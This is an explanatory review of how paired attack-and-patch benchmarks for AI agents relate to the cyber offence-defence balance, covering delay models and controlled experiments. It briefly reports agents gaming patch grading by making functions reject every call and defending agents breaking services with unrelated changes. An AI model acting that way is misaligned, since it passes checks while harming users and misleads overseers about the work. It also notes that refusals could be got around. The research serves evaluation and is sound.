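# Factors outside the model that paired task scores leave out of offence-defence balance

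## What paired task scores measure and what offence-defence balance means

A paired evaluation is a test in which one AI model attempts matched attacking and defending tasks, usually on the same targets. Most such tests concern software security. The attacking task is typically to exploit a flaw in a program, which means producing a working way to use it to break in or do damage. The defending task is to patch the flaw, which means changing the program to remove it. Biology raises a similar question, since knowledge about pathogens can help people spread disease or develop vaccines. The offence-defence balance, an older idea from the study of war, is how hard or costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, under stated conditions.

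Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, point out that a developer's or government's decision to release a model depends partly on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, wrote that testing both sides on a single set of systems allowed them to assess this balance. How well paired scores measure the balance depends on what the scores count and on which meaning of "balance" is intended.

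### Detect, exploit and patch

BountyBench, a test built by Zhang and colleagues, contains 25 real software systems and 40 known flaws, all taken from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Each flaw yields three tasks. One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. Its code let users delete other people's projects because it did not check whether they had the right to do so.

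In the Detect task, an agent (a model plus the software it uses to run commands and edit files) receives the code, a running copy of the system and some user accounts, but no hint about the flaw. It must submit a working exploit. An evaluation program runs the exploit on the flawed version and then on repaired versions. The agent passes if the exploit works on the flawed version and fails on at least one repaired version, because this shows that the exploit depends on the flaw that the repair removed. An exploit that crashes the server or destroys data also counts.

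In the Exploit task, the agent receives a description of the flaw and a specific goal, which in the Lunary case is to delete a named project. The evaluator checks that the exploit deletes the project on the flawed version but not on the repaired one. In the Patch task, the agent also receives a description of the flaw and edits the code to fix it. The evaluator restarts the system, tests ordinary functions such as registering a user, and runs an exploit that the researchers wrote beforehand. The patch passes if the ordinary functions still work and the exploit fails. One agent passed by adding one condition to one line, so that users could delete only their own organisation's projects.

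In these tests, "Detect" means finding a flaw in code. BountyBench has no task for noticing an attack that is under way. Attackers and defenders both need to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it, so a Detect score cannot be counted as attack or defence without further argument.

Other tests grade the same three tasks differently. EVMBench covers smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the agent in detect mode writes an audit report, and a language model judges how many of the known flaws the report contains. In exploit mode, the evaluator looks for changes on a local copy of the blockchain, such as money moved between accounts. Two tests can therefore both have a "detect" score, although one requires a single working attack and the other a complete list of flaws.

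A pass on an attacking task is also stronger evidence of success than a pass on a defending task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) observe in *CWE-bench* that a working exploit is its own proof, whereas a patch that stops the known exploit may leave variants of it open or may simply have disabled the feature. In their example of a file server, an attacker needs only one function that fails to check which file the user has asked for, while a defender has to find every such function without disabling downloads, the server's purpose. *PatchBench* (2026) raises the same concern about grading against one supplied exploit, since a patch may suppress the crash that the exploit triggers without removing its cause. Patch scores are therefore more likely than exploit scores to overstate the agent's ability, by an amount that depends on how many further attacks the researchers tried.

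### What a score is

A score is a success rate per attempt, or per small number of attempts, under fixed conditions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report two versions. Pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@4 is the share of tasks on which at least one of four attempts succeeds. These can differ widely. A model that solves every task half the time, with independent attempts, scores 50% on pass@1 and about 94% on pass@4. BountyBench allows up to three attempts. Which version matters depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can retry unnoticed has a success rate close to pass@4, while a maintainer who installs a bad patch may not learn of it until somebody breaks in.

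The fixed conditions include a time limit, the tools, the information in the instructions, and rules for special cases. In CWE-bench, an agent has one hour and no internet access, and a refusal by the model's safety filter counts as a failure. The tools alone can change how a model's attack and defence scores compare. In BountyBench, OpenAI's model o3 solved 90% of Patch tasks and 47.5% of Exploit tasks when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding agent. Inside an agent written by the researchers, it solved 35% and 37.5%. o3 would therefore seem to favour defenders if tested only with the first agent, but would seem roughly neutral with the second.

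The difference between an attack score and a repair score is also hard to interpret. Heldt and colleagues designed their attack and repair tasks around the same flaws, but they call the difference a "score contrast" because the two roles have different criteria for success. Scoring ten points higher on repair than on attack therefore does not mean that defenders are ten points ahead on a common scale. Dollar values might provide one, and Zhang and colleagues convert Detect and Patch results into dollars using the bounties that companies had paid. They say the harm from an attack is harder to quantify, so they give no dollar figure for Exploit, which is the figure a claim about balance would need most.

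### What "balance" has meant

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from international relations, where the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 to help explain when states go to war. If the available technology favours defence, neither side gains much by striking, and war becomes less likely. Critics complained that the balance had no agreed definition and that there was no way to measure it. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio means a stronger defence. By an old rule of thumb, an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender, which gives a ratio of three if soldiers cost both sides the same.

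The definition assumes that the attacker wants territory, and it counts the cost of succeeding rather than the cost of trying. Neither part is easy to apply to cyberattacks, because attackers have many different goals and the costs are hard to estimate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differ by six orders of magnitude.

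Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, departs from the ratio in two ways. First, Slayton compares the value of an operation to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defence to the defender, minus its cost. Second, Slayton defines the balance for a particular pair of adversaries, with their own skills and goals, and so argues that the general claim "cyberspace favours offence" is not meaningful. In this account, the effect of technology depends on the organisations that run it. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a short Belfer Center brief based on the article, Slayton grants that a large system will contain more flaws than its defenders can find, but adds that defenders have full access to their own systems and can check code before release, scan continually and keep software up to date. Slayton attributes attackers' successes mainly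 to poor management by defenders and to the attackers' simpler goals.

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. In a later reply to a reviewer, *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) put the attackers' costs at probably hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at tens of millions. Much of the attackers' spending went on intelligence, because knowledge of how the plant's machinery behaved was not generally stored on any computer. The cost ratio therefore strongly favoured the defence. But both sides appear to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so these costs were unlikely to have determined what either side did. Slayton stresses that the estimates are rough, and Stuxnet was an unusual operation. Still, the case shows that a cost comparison can favour one side even when the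 adversaries base their decisions on something else.

In the same exchange, the reviewer, Brandon Valeriano, suggested that wargames and practice networks could supply probabilities of success. Slayton had asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's annual defence exercise about this in 2015, and learned that nobody recorded how many attempts each break-in took and that the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of data. Paired evaluations of AI models solve the record-keeping problem, since a computer logs every attempt, but they don't remove the artificiality.

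Slayton also found writers using "balance" to mean the gain per unit of effort or the advantage of moving first. Lohn adds the extent of the damage, the power to coerce a rival, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it more useful to ask which way AI shifts the balance than where the balance stands. Of these meanings, a paired score comes closest to gain per unit of effort, but the only gain it counts is passing a test. It leaves out the value of the target and the skill of the organisation defending it, which largely determine the balance in Slayton's account.

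### One flaw from release to repair

Suppose a vendor of file servers releases a new version in January in which one function fails to check who is requesting a file. Anyone who notices the error can then read other people's files on every server running that version. In May a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, but the servers remain vulnerable, and someone else may have found the flaw in March. The vendor's staff confirm the report, weigh it against other work, write a patch and release it in June with a public notice. The time from finding the flaw to releasing the fix is the repair lag, and a flaw that is attacked before a fix exists is a zero-day. Customers learn from the notice that they should update, but attackers can also use it to locate the flaw. A clinic that uses the server installs the patch in September. Its installation lag is three months, during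 which attackers can study both the notice and the patch.

In this story, an attacker can strike at any point until the clinic installs the update. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in cryptographic software, likewise counts a flaw as exploitable from the release of the code until the affected client installs the patch. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of reported flaws, treats "fix ready" and "fix deployed" as separate states, and proposes that each organisation running the software have its own "deployed" state. The clinic may be protected before the pharmacy next door is. Installation is also only one step in patch management, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as identifying, prioritising, acquiring, installing and verifying patches across an organisation.

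The table sets the stages, which roughly follow CERT/CC's own list of phases, against the three paired tasks.

| Stage | What happens | Paired task |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A programmer makes an error and the vendor releases the code | None |
| Discovery | A researcher, the vendor or an attacker finds the flaw | Detect |
| Report and validation | The finder informs the vendor, whose staff reproduce the flaw and rank its urgency | Exploit, for the reproducing only |
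| Fix | The vendor writes, tests and releases a patch | Patch, for the writing and part of the testing |
| Installation | Each organisation updates its own systems | None |
| Attack, at any stage before installation | Somebody uses the flaw against a live system | Exploit, for the working method only |

The entry for validation follows Zhang and colleagues, who liken their Exploit task to a company reproducing a reported flaw. The "attacking" score therefore also measures something that defenders need. Public records contain little about the start and end of a flaw's life, the two stages that have no paired task. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to reconstruct the timelines of flaws from open data. They had no source for when a flaw entered the code, and each organisation has its own installation date, which is not public.

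### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they can do, whom they target and how the target is defended. For example, a criminal group with rented tools and no special expertise wants ransom payments and will attack any clinic whose file server it can reach over the internet. The clinics install updates every three months, keep backups at a separate site and have nobody watching the network at night.

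If the attacker is instead a foreign intelligence service that wants one ministry's correspondence, and the ministry installs updates within two days and has staff on watch around the clock, the software, its flaw and the model's two scores may all be the same. But a tool that turns a public notice into a working exploit overnight helps the criminals, who have three months to use it, much more than it helps the intelligence service, which has two days and must also stay hidden.

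Lohn sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated "hacktivists", thrill seekers and insiders, and defenders by type and size, from national governments down to small firms. An insider such as a disgruntled employee already has access and may not need an exploit, so an exploit score is a poor measure of the danger that attacker poses. Lohn also notes that the target and the defender are often different organisations, as when a firm buys its protection from several suppliers. Some tests include a kind of threat model. In CWE-bench, the agent receives one along with the code, describing what to guard against. This guides the search for flaws but doesn't specify how many attackers there are or how soon anyone will install the patch.

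### Where the omitted factors enter

Four conditions outside the test affect how a paired score relates to real-world harm: institutional adoption, delay, the attackers' numbers and motives, and the cost of detecting attacks.

The first outside factor for defenders is adoption. A model's patch score measures how well it patches when someone runs it on the right code with the right instructions. If the volunteers who maintain a widely used program never run the model, or a clinic's only technician has no time to learn it, it won't protect their systems, however high its score. Attackers also have to adopt new tools, but they don't need approval from a procurement office.

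Paired task scores leave out the delay between writing a patch and installing it. In a test, the evaluator immediately applies the patch to the only copy of the software, so the repair counts as soon as it passes. In practice, the vendor must still release the patch, and thousands of organisations must install it, each at its own pace. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studies large firms that received early access to an Anthropic model for finding flaws. Mosk acknowledges that a vendor's fix does not show whether or when users installed it, so the results concern disclosure and repair, not the security of software in use.

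An exploit score doesn't account for how many attackers there are or what motivates them, and both affect whether an attack is attempted. An agent in a test attacks because it is instructed to, whereas a flaw in real software does harm only if somebody finds it, wants what it gives access to and thinks the attempt is worth the risk. The value of defence also depends on attackers. As Mosk argues, finding a flaw is worth something to a defender only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it, so a model could repair many flaws without preventing any attacks.

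A defender may still notice an attack and intervene after it has begun, because breaking into one machine is seldom the attacker's final aim, and the further steps to stealing data or halting a hospital's operations take time. Noticing costs money, since staff must look through alerts that are mostly false, and intervening may cut off legitimate users. Most tests include no defender to do this. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, had the same Anthropic model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Mosk records that the network had no active defenders.

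## Theory: how delay and the number of attackers change the balance

Researchers have modelled two of these conditions mathematically, delay and the number of attackers. The models have different assumptions and some contradict each other, but in all of them two equally skilled sides can get very unequal results.

### The race after disclosure

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models what happens after somebody publishes a flaw. The vendor has to write a patch and users have to install it, while attackers have to write an exploit. A system is exposed on a given day if it lacks the patch and an exploit exists.

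Lohn and Jackson fitted a separate curve to each of the three delays, using data from studies published between 2015 and 2018. Vendors had a patch ready before disclosure for 78% of flaws, so the model covers the other 22%. Vendors write many of the patches for these flaws within days but take far longer over the rest. The curve is a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.57. Because this value is below one, the longer a flaw has gone without a patch, the less likely it is to get one soon. Installation follows an exponential curve. Each day, about one in 144 of the systems still without the patch gets it, so half have it after about 100 days. About half of flaws have an exploit within 50 days, and some never get one.

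The exposed share is the share of systems without the patch multiplied by the share of flaws with an exploit. It peaks at 41% on day 55, when roughly 78% of systems lack the patch and roughly 52% of flaws have an exploit. After a year it is still 8.5%.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), the policy report that accompanies the equations, shortens the delays one at a time. Making installation five times faster lowers the peak by about 25%. Removing the delay in writing patches lowers it by only about 13%, because writing patches was not the slow part. If exploits become instant and nothing else changes, 60% more systems are exposed on day 100 than in the baseline.

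In the case most relevant to paired evaluations, exploits and patches both become instant. The two sides would tie on a paired test, but 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than before, because attackers would lose their only delay while defenders would keep the longer of their two, installing the patch. Installation would stay slow because some systems can't go offline for updates and administrators hesitate to install a patch that might break something. Lohn later cited a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024.

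The model treats the three delays as independent, which may be wrong if the flaws that are easiest to exploit are also the easiest to patch. It also ignores the time attackers need to spread an exploit once they have it. Lohn and Jackson offer their numbers to make assumptions explicit, not to make forecasts, and their baseline for exploit writing is now out of date. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, and broke into a first real system in under four hours. For at least some flaws, the instant-exploit case is now closer to the truth than the 50-day case.

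### Whether the flaws run out

The models differ on whether the supply of flaws runs out. Lohn and Jackson use a power law, in which the number of new flaws found per week is C·t^(−α). C is the rate in the first week, t is the time in weeks, and α determines how quickly the rate falls. α is about 3 for basic fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until it crashes, and about 0.4 for people in bug bounty programmes, taken together. With Lohn and Jackson's estimates of C, which come from different programs, the fuzzer would find about 43 flaws in total, however long it ran. The bounty hunters would find about 97 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years.

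If α is above one, the total number of flaws a tool can find is finite, so a faster tool lets a vendor find them all before releasing the software. If α is below one, the tool never runs out of flaws to find, and a better tool keeps finding more that defenders have to patch and attackers can use. Lohn and Jackson therefore favour tools that search faster over tools that search more creatively. They grant that no program has infinitely many flaws, but see no sign that human searchers are near the limit.

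Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, assume a fixed number of flaws and reach a more hopeful conclusion for the long run. They study how the balance changes when both sides invest more, and let the cost ratio of attack to defence depend on how much the defender spends. If the ratio were fixed at three to one, $3 million of attack would just overcome $1 million of defence, and $6 million would just overcome $2 million.

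In their model of cyberattacks, a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. Nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and twice the effort finds twice as many until none are left. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

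A × (N − D) / N

In a system with ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days if each side finds one flaw and 2.5 if each finds five. The number falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if both find all ten. Equal growth in effort therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use the ones the defender missed, but with enough effort on both sides the defender misses none.

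The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion, where a thin defensive line has weak points and a dense one does not. It does not appear everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack defeats the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker finds a gap.
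- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. So if both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many attacking missiles get through.

Software may fail the first condition because of installation lag. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants a flaw patched as one defender, and in their model the flaw is harmless once this defender has found it. But a clinic that has not yet installed the fix is still open to attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not work out this case, but a small change to their formula covers it. Suppose a share u of systems lacks the fix when the attack comes, so that a flaw both sides have found still works against that share. If each side finds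 A of the N flaws, the attacker can expect to have A − (1 − u)A²/N usable flaws against a typical system. If u is more than half, this number never falls as both sides find more flaws. With ten flaws and u = 0.6, it is 4 when each side finds five flaws and 6 when each finds all ten. The later, defensive phase therefore arrives only if most users install fixes before attackers strike.

Two other assumptions matter for AI. If attackers and defenders search with similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate favours the defender. But programmers also add new flaws, so the defender comes out ahead in the long run only by finding flaws faster than programmers add them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly forecasts that, with current AI models, searching for flaws will favour defence in the long run, while slow patching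 and old systems leave people acutely vulnerable in the meantime.

### More attackers and more attempts

Lohn and Jackson count exposed systems whether or not anybody attacks them, and Garfinkel and Dafoe consider one attacker at a time. Lohn's 2025 review also covers the number of attackers, but without equations. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how well each would hold at four levels of AI ability, from fallible assistants to systems limited only by mathematics and physics.

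One argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one success. If AI lets them try ten times as often, defenders must make each attempt about ten times less likely to succeed to keep the number of break-ins the same. Lohn imagines a defender's AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and an attacker's weaker AI that finds only a thousand. The defender's AI would score far higher, but the attacker still gets in if the defender missed even one of the thousand. This depends on the two systems searching at random, because if the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's AI finds, the attacker has nothing to use.

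Defenders, however, outnumber attackers and can pool what they learn. When one organisation discovers an attack technique, security companies can automatically warn all their customers. Attackers who share techniques risk tipping off defenders who read the same forums. More attacks also give defenders more chances to trace an attacker's equipment and shut it down. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, lists how much attackers coordinate as one of the unknowns that will decide the outcome.

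Lohn's arguments about delay are consistent with the earlier equations. Users tolerate only so many restarts, and organisations require approvals before staff may buy a tool or wipe a compromised machine. Lohn therefore expects AI to help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary and does not weight them, so the review lists factors that could shift the balance but not the size of their effects.

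How much the number of attempts matters also depends on what attackers want. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe a criminal who wants the largest total profit from many victims and is limited mainly by human labour. If an AI agent makes each attempt cheap enough, the criminal can profit even when 99 out of 100 attempts fail. A low exploit score would therefore be weak evidence that defenders are safe from such an attacker. Zhuo and colleagues make this economic argument in a position paper and do not measure the profits.

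Two recent models combine delay with the volume of attacks. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) treat open flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. If AI speeds up the arrival of flaws, the writing of exploits and the patching by the same factor, successful exploits can increase by more than that factor. As the queue grows, defenders have to divide a limited capacity among more flaws, while attackers have more targets to choose from.

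Cosandal and colleagues add a group of attackers that grows while a flaw stays open, because attackers attract other attackers. In their main model, the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the group's growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity, which is the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. Even when the expected number is infinite, most flaws attract few attacks, but the rare ones that stay open for a very long time attract so many that they dominate the average.

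The result implies that defenders gain little from improving only the faster of the two processes. For a fixed total of discovery and patching rates, Cosandal and colleagues prove that the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. In their numerical example, AI strengthens both sides by the same factor. Patching keeps up, but the attackers' growth overtakes discovery and the average becomes infinite. Real attackers are finite in number and lose interest in old flaws. In a second version of the model, where interest fades, the number of attackers targeting each flaw eventually falls.

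### A small model with fixed scores

The following model is this text's own illustration and is much simpler than the ones above. Its purpose is to vary delay and the number of attackers while the paired scores stay the same. Let x be the exploit score, read as the chance that attackers have a working exploit for a given flaw. Let p be the patch score, read as the chance that the vendor produces a fix that works. Three more quantities come from outside the test:

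- m is the daily installation rate, which equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the median delay in days.
- h is the daily rate at which attackers reach a vulnerable system.
- a is the number of days from the fix to the first attack.

Suppose first that a fix exists. During the first a days nobody attacks, and users install the fix at rate m, so a share exp(−m·a) of systems is still vulnerable when the attacks begin. From then on, each of these systems is in a race between installation at rate m and an attack at rate h. With constant rates, the attack comes first with probability h/(h + m). The share of systems lost is therefore

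L = exp(−m·a) × h/(h + m)

If there is no working fix, which happens with probability 1 − p, attackers eventually reach every system, since the model has no time limit. All this matters only if attackers have a working exploit, so the overall expected loss is

x × [(1 − p) + p·L]

Suppose x is 0.5 and p is 0.9, which looks like a comfortable lead for defenders. Suppose also that attacks start on the day of the fix, so a is zero, and that each attacker reaches 0.1% of systems a day. The 43-day median in the table comes from records of how long organisations take to install fixes, and the other inputs are invented.

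| Attackers | Median installation delay | m (per day) | h (per day) | Lost despite a fix (L) | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 days | 0.016 | 0.05 | 76% | 39% |
| 50 | 3 days | 0.231 | 0.05 | 18% | 13% |
| 1 | 43 days | 0.016 | 0.001 | 5.8% | 7.6% |

In the first row, m is 0.693/43, or about 0.016, and L is 0.05/0.066, or about 76%. The overall loss is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.76), or about 39%. The scores are the same in every row, but cutting the delay to three days reduces the loss by two thirds, and cutting the number of attackers from fifty to one reduces it by four fifths.

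The patch score matters much less when installation is slow. With fifty attackers and a 43-day delay, a perfect patch score would lower the loss only from 39% to 38%, while halving the delay would lower it to 32%. A head start also helps defenders more when they install fixes quickly. If the first attack comes a week after the fix, the loss falls from 39% to 35% with the 43-day delay, but from 13% to about 7% with the three-day delay.

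Some of these figures depend heavily on how the model handles time and attackers. A lone attacker who reaches 0.1% of systems a day needs almost two years to reach half of them. Counting only the first year's losses lowers the third row from 7.6% to about 4% and hardly changes the first two. The model also assumes that either all the attackers have a working exploit or none do. If each of the fifty tried separately and anyone who succeeded shared the exploit with the rest, x would be close to 1 and the loss in the first row would double to 78%. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to what many attackers can achieve, as with pass@1 and pass@4.

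### Detection, recovery and attackers who adapt

In the small model, a system is lost as soon as an attacker with a working exploit reaches it. The model leaves out detection, but the risk of discovery may make attackers hold back. Lohn and Jackson include this trade-off in a model of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to an organisation's staff. Every extra email raises the chance that somebody clicks, but also the chance that somebody reports the campaign and alerts the defenders. With a click rate of 3%, the attacker does best by sending 26 emails and has a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI-written emails raise the click rate to 30%, the attacker does best with nine emails and the chance rises to 84%. If detection software then flags a quarter of the emails, the best number drops to two and the chance returns to 28%. Better detection changes how often attackers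 try as well as how often they succeed, whereas h in the small model is fixed.

The small model also leaves out recovery. It treats an attack that staff reverse from a backup within an hour the same as one that forces a hospital to turn patients away for weeks. Lohn notes that defenders can limit damage in advance by keeping secure backups, manual controls or paper ballots, none of which affects a patch score.

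The model unrealistically assumes that all systems have the same installation rate and the same exposure to attackers. If half of all systems resemble the first row of the table and half the second, the average loss is 26%, but three quarters of it falls on the slow half. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that repair times were heavy-tailed, meaning that some flaws stayed open far longer than a constant rate would predict. If installation delays are also heavy-tailed, the formula will understate the losses among the slowest users.

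Attackers also respond to what defenders do. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) compares rules for deciding which flaws to patch first, using a game in which attackers choose which exploits to develop. Replaying past attacks against a new rule omits this response, because the recorded attackers were reacting to older defences. The paper also cites a model by Bono in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI, and one organisation's defence can redirect the attacker to another. An organisation that cuts its installation delay from 43 days to three may therefore reduce its own losses partly by increasing another's. Adding up each organisation's savings would then overstate the total benefit.

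## Controlled experiments: what happens when paired tests add operating conditions

The attack and patch scores were fixed in the small model above. In practice, the scores change when researchers change what counts as a successful defence, for example by requiring the service to keep working for its users. In several experiments, this requirement alone reverses which side appears to be ahead.

### One contest, three definitions of defence

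Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, an online training platform for security testers. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable servers. One agent on each team attacked the other team's server while a second agent defended its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Defenders had an administrator's login to their server, while attackers had only the network address of their target.

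Each match had two teams, which gave 46 attempts at each role. Attackers gained initial access, meaning they could log in or run commands on the other server, in 13 attempts (28.3%). Defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 (54.3%). Balassone and colleagues compared the two rates with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal. The probability was 0.019, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so defenders were ahead by this measure.

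Stricter definitions of defensive success removed the defenders' lead. Only 11 teams (23.9%) patched a flaw and kept their service fully available, and only seven (15.2%) did both and kept the intruder out. Defending agents often disrupted the service by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Of the 11 matches that had a winner, only three were won by capturing flags, the files that prove a break-in, and the other eight were decided by uptime.

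Attackers had the higher success rate under both stricter definitions, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.81 and p = 0.21). Balassone and colleagues call this "near-parity", but the sample is too small to establish that. When defence means a patch plus full availability, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Under the strictest definition, it runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. If attackers really had the 13-point lead observed under the strictest definition, an experiment this small would still fail to detect it more than half the time. To show that the sides are about equal, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as equal, then run enough matches to rule out larger ones.

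Balassone and colleagues also treated the attack and defence results as independent, which they call the conservative choice. It isn't conservative for the strictest definition, because every break-in means the other team's defence failed. A paired test (McNemar's) gives p = 0.26 on the same counts of 13 break-ins and seven complete defences.

There are other reasons for caution. People had to step in when agents got stuck or lost focus. Hack The Box does not publish a list of each server's flaws, so a failed attack could mean a good defence, an overlooked flaw or an idle agent. The platform closed these contests in June 2025, so the experiment cannot be repeated exactly. The first two authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the experiment, and the paper urges defenders to adopt it. That interest probably doesn't explain the main result, since the fall from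 54.3% to 23.9% makes the firm's defending agents look worse.

Contests like this put attack and defence on a common scale, which separate exploit and patch scores lack, but the organisers choose how many points each earns. A team on Hack The Box could earn up to 300 points for captured flags and up to 200 for uptime. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes a later set of ten contests from the same firm, in which the first flag on a server is worth 100 points and each round of uptime 13. Eight rounds of service therefore roughly offset one break-in. A hospital would weigh uptime against break-ins differently from a hobbyist running a website, and different weights could change who wins.

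### Patches that block the attack and the users

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 541 real attacks on smart contracts, shows the same effect with newer models. It recreates the state of the blockchain at the time of each attack. To grade a patch, the evaluator first replays the original attack, which must fail or earn less than 1% of what it originally earned. It then replays past transactions by ordinary users, all of which must still succeed.

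OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex coding agent, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. Its patch score would be 47.9%, slightly above its exploit score, if patches had to block the attack but not keep ordinary transactions working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept ordinary transactions working in only 1.1%. The easiest way to stop an attack on a function is to make the function reject every call. Huang and colleagues saw agents do this, so they included ordinary transactions in the grading.

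| Test and model | What counts as defence | Attack | Defence | Side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server contest, Claude Sonnet 4 | At least one flaw patched | 28.3% | 54.3% | Defence by 26 points |
| Server contest, Claude Sonnet 4 | Patched, service fully available | 28.3% | 23.9% | Attack by 4 |
| Server contest, Claude Sonnet 4 | Patched, available, no intruder | 28.3% | 15.2% | Attack by 13 |
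| Smart contracts, GPT-5.5 | Attack blocked | 43.7% | 47.9% | Defence by 4 |
| Smart contracts, GPT-5.5 | Attack blocked, normal use preserved | 43.7% | 23.4% | Attack by 20 |
| Smart contracts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack blocked | 20.2% | 98.9% | Defence by 79 |
| Smart contracts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack blocked, normal use preserved | 20.2% | 1.1% | Attack by 19 |

The last column shows how the definition changes the result, but the numbers are not distances on a common scale. CyberChainBench scores exploits by the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent took across 200 cases, while it scores patches as pass or fail across 94 cases. It also reports two different patch scores for one older model, GPT-5.2, with 24.5% in one table and 17.5% in another.

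The 94 patching cases are unusual because most smart contract owners cannot change the code after releasing it. Of the 541 contracts, 388 had no upgrade mechanism, so even perfect patches would not have helped their users once the contracts were live.

### Benchmarks whose gaps point in opposite directions

The three commercial coding agents in BountyBench all did better at patching than at exploiting. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 87.5% on Patch and 57.5% on Exploit, and OpenAI's Codex scored 90% and 32.5% with the smaller model o4-mini. The scores for Codex with o3 appear above. The five agents that Zhang and colleagues built were more balanced, with patch scores of 35% to 60% and exploit scores of 37.5% to 67.5%. The best exploiter of the five, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better at exploiting than at patching.

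Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents' file-editing tools help more with patches than with exploits. Safety training may also have lowered some of the exploit scores. Codex refused to continue 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, whereas o3 refused 0.37% of the time in the researchers' own agent. For an attacker who can get around the refusals, the gap between patching and exploiting would be smaller than the gap in the Codex scores.

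In EVMbench, by contrast, offence scores higher. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and describes detection and patching as weaker. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* quotes slightly different figures from the original paper, with a best detection score of 45.6% and a best exploit score of 72.2%. The detection score covers 120 flaws, while the exploit score covers a selection of 24.

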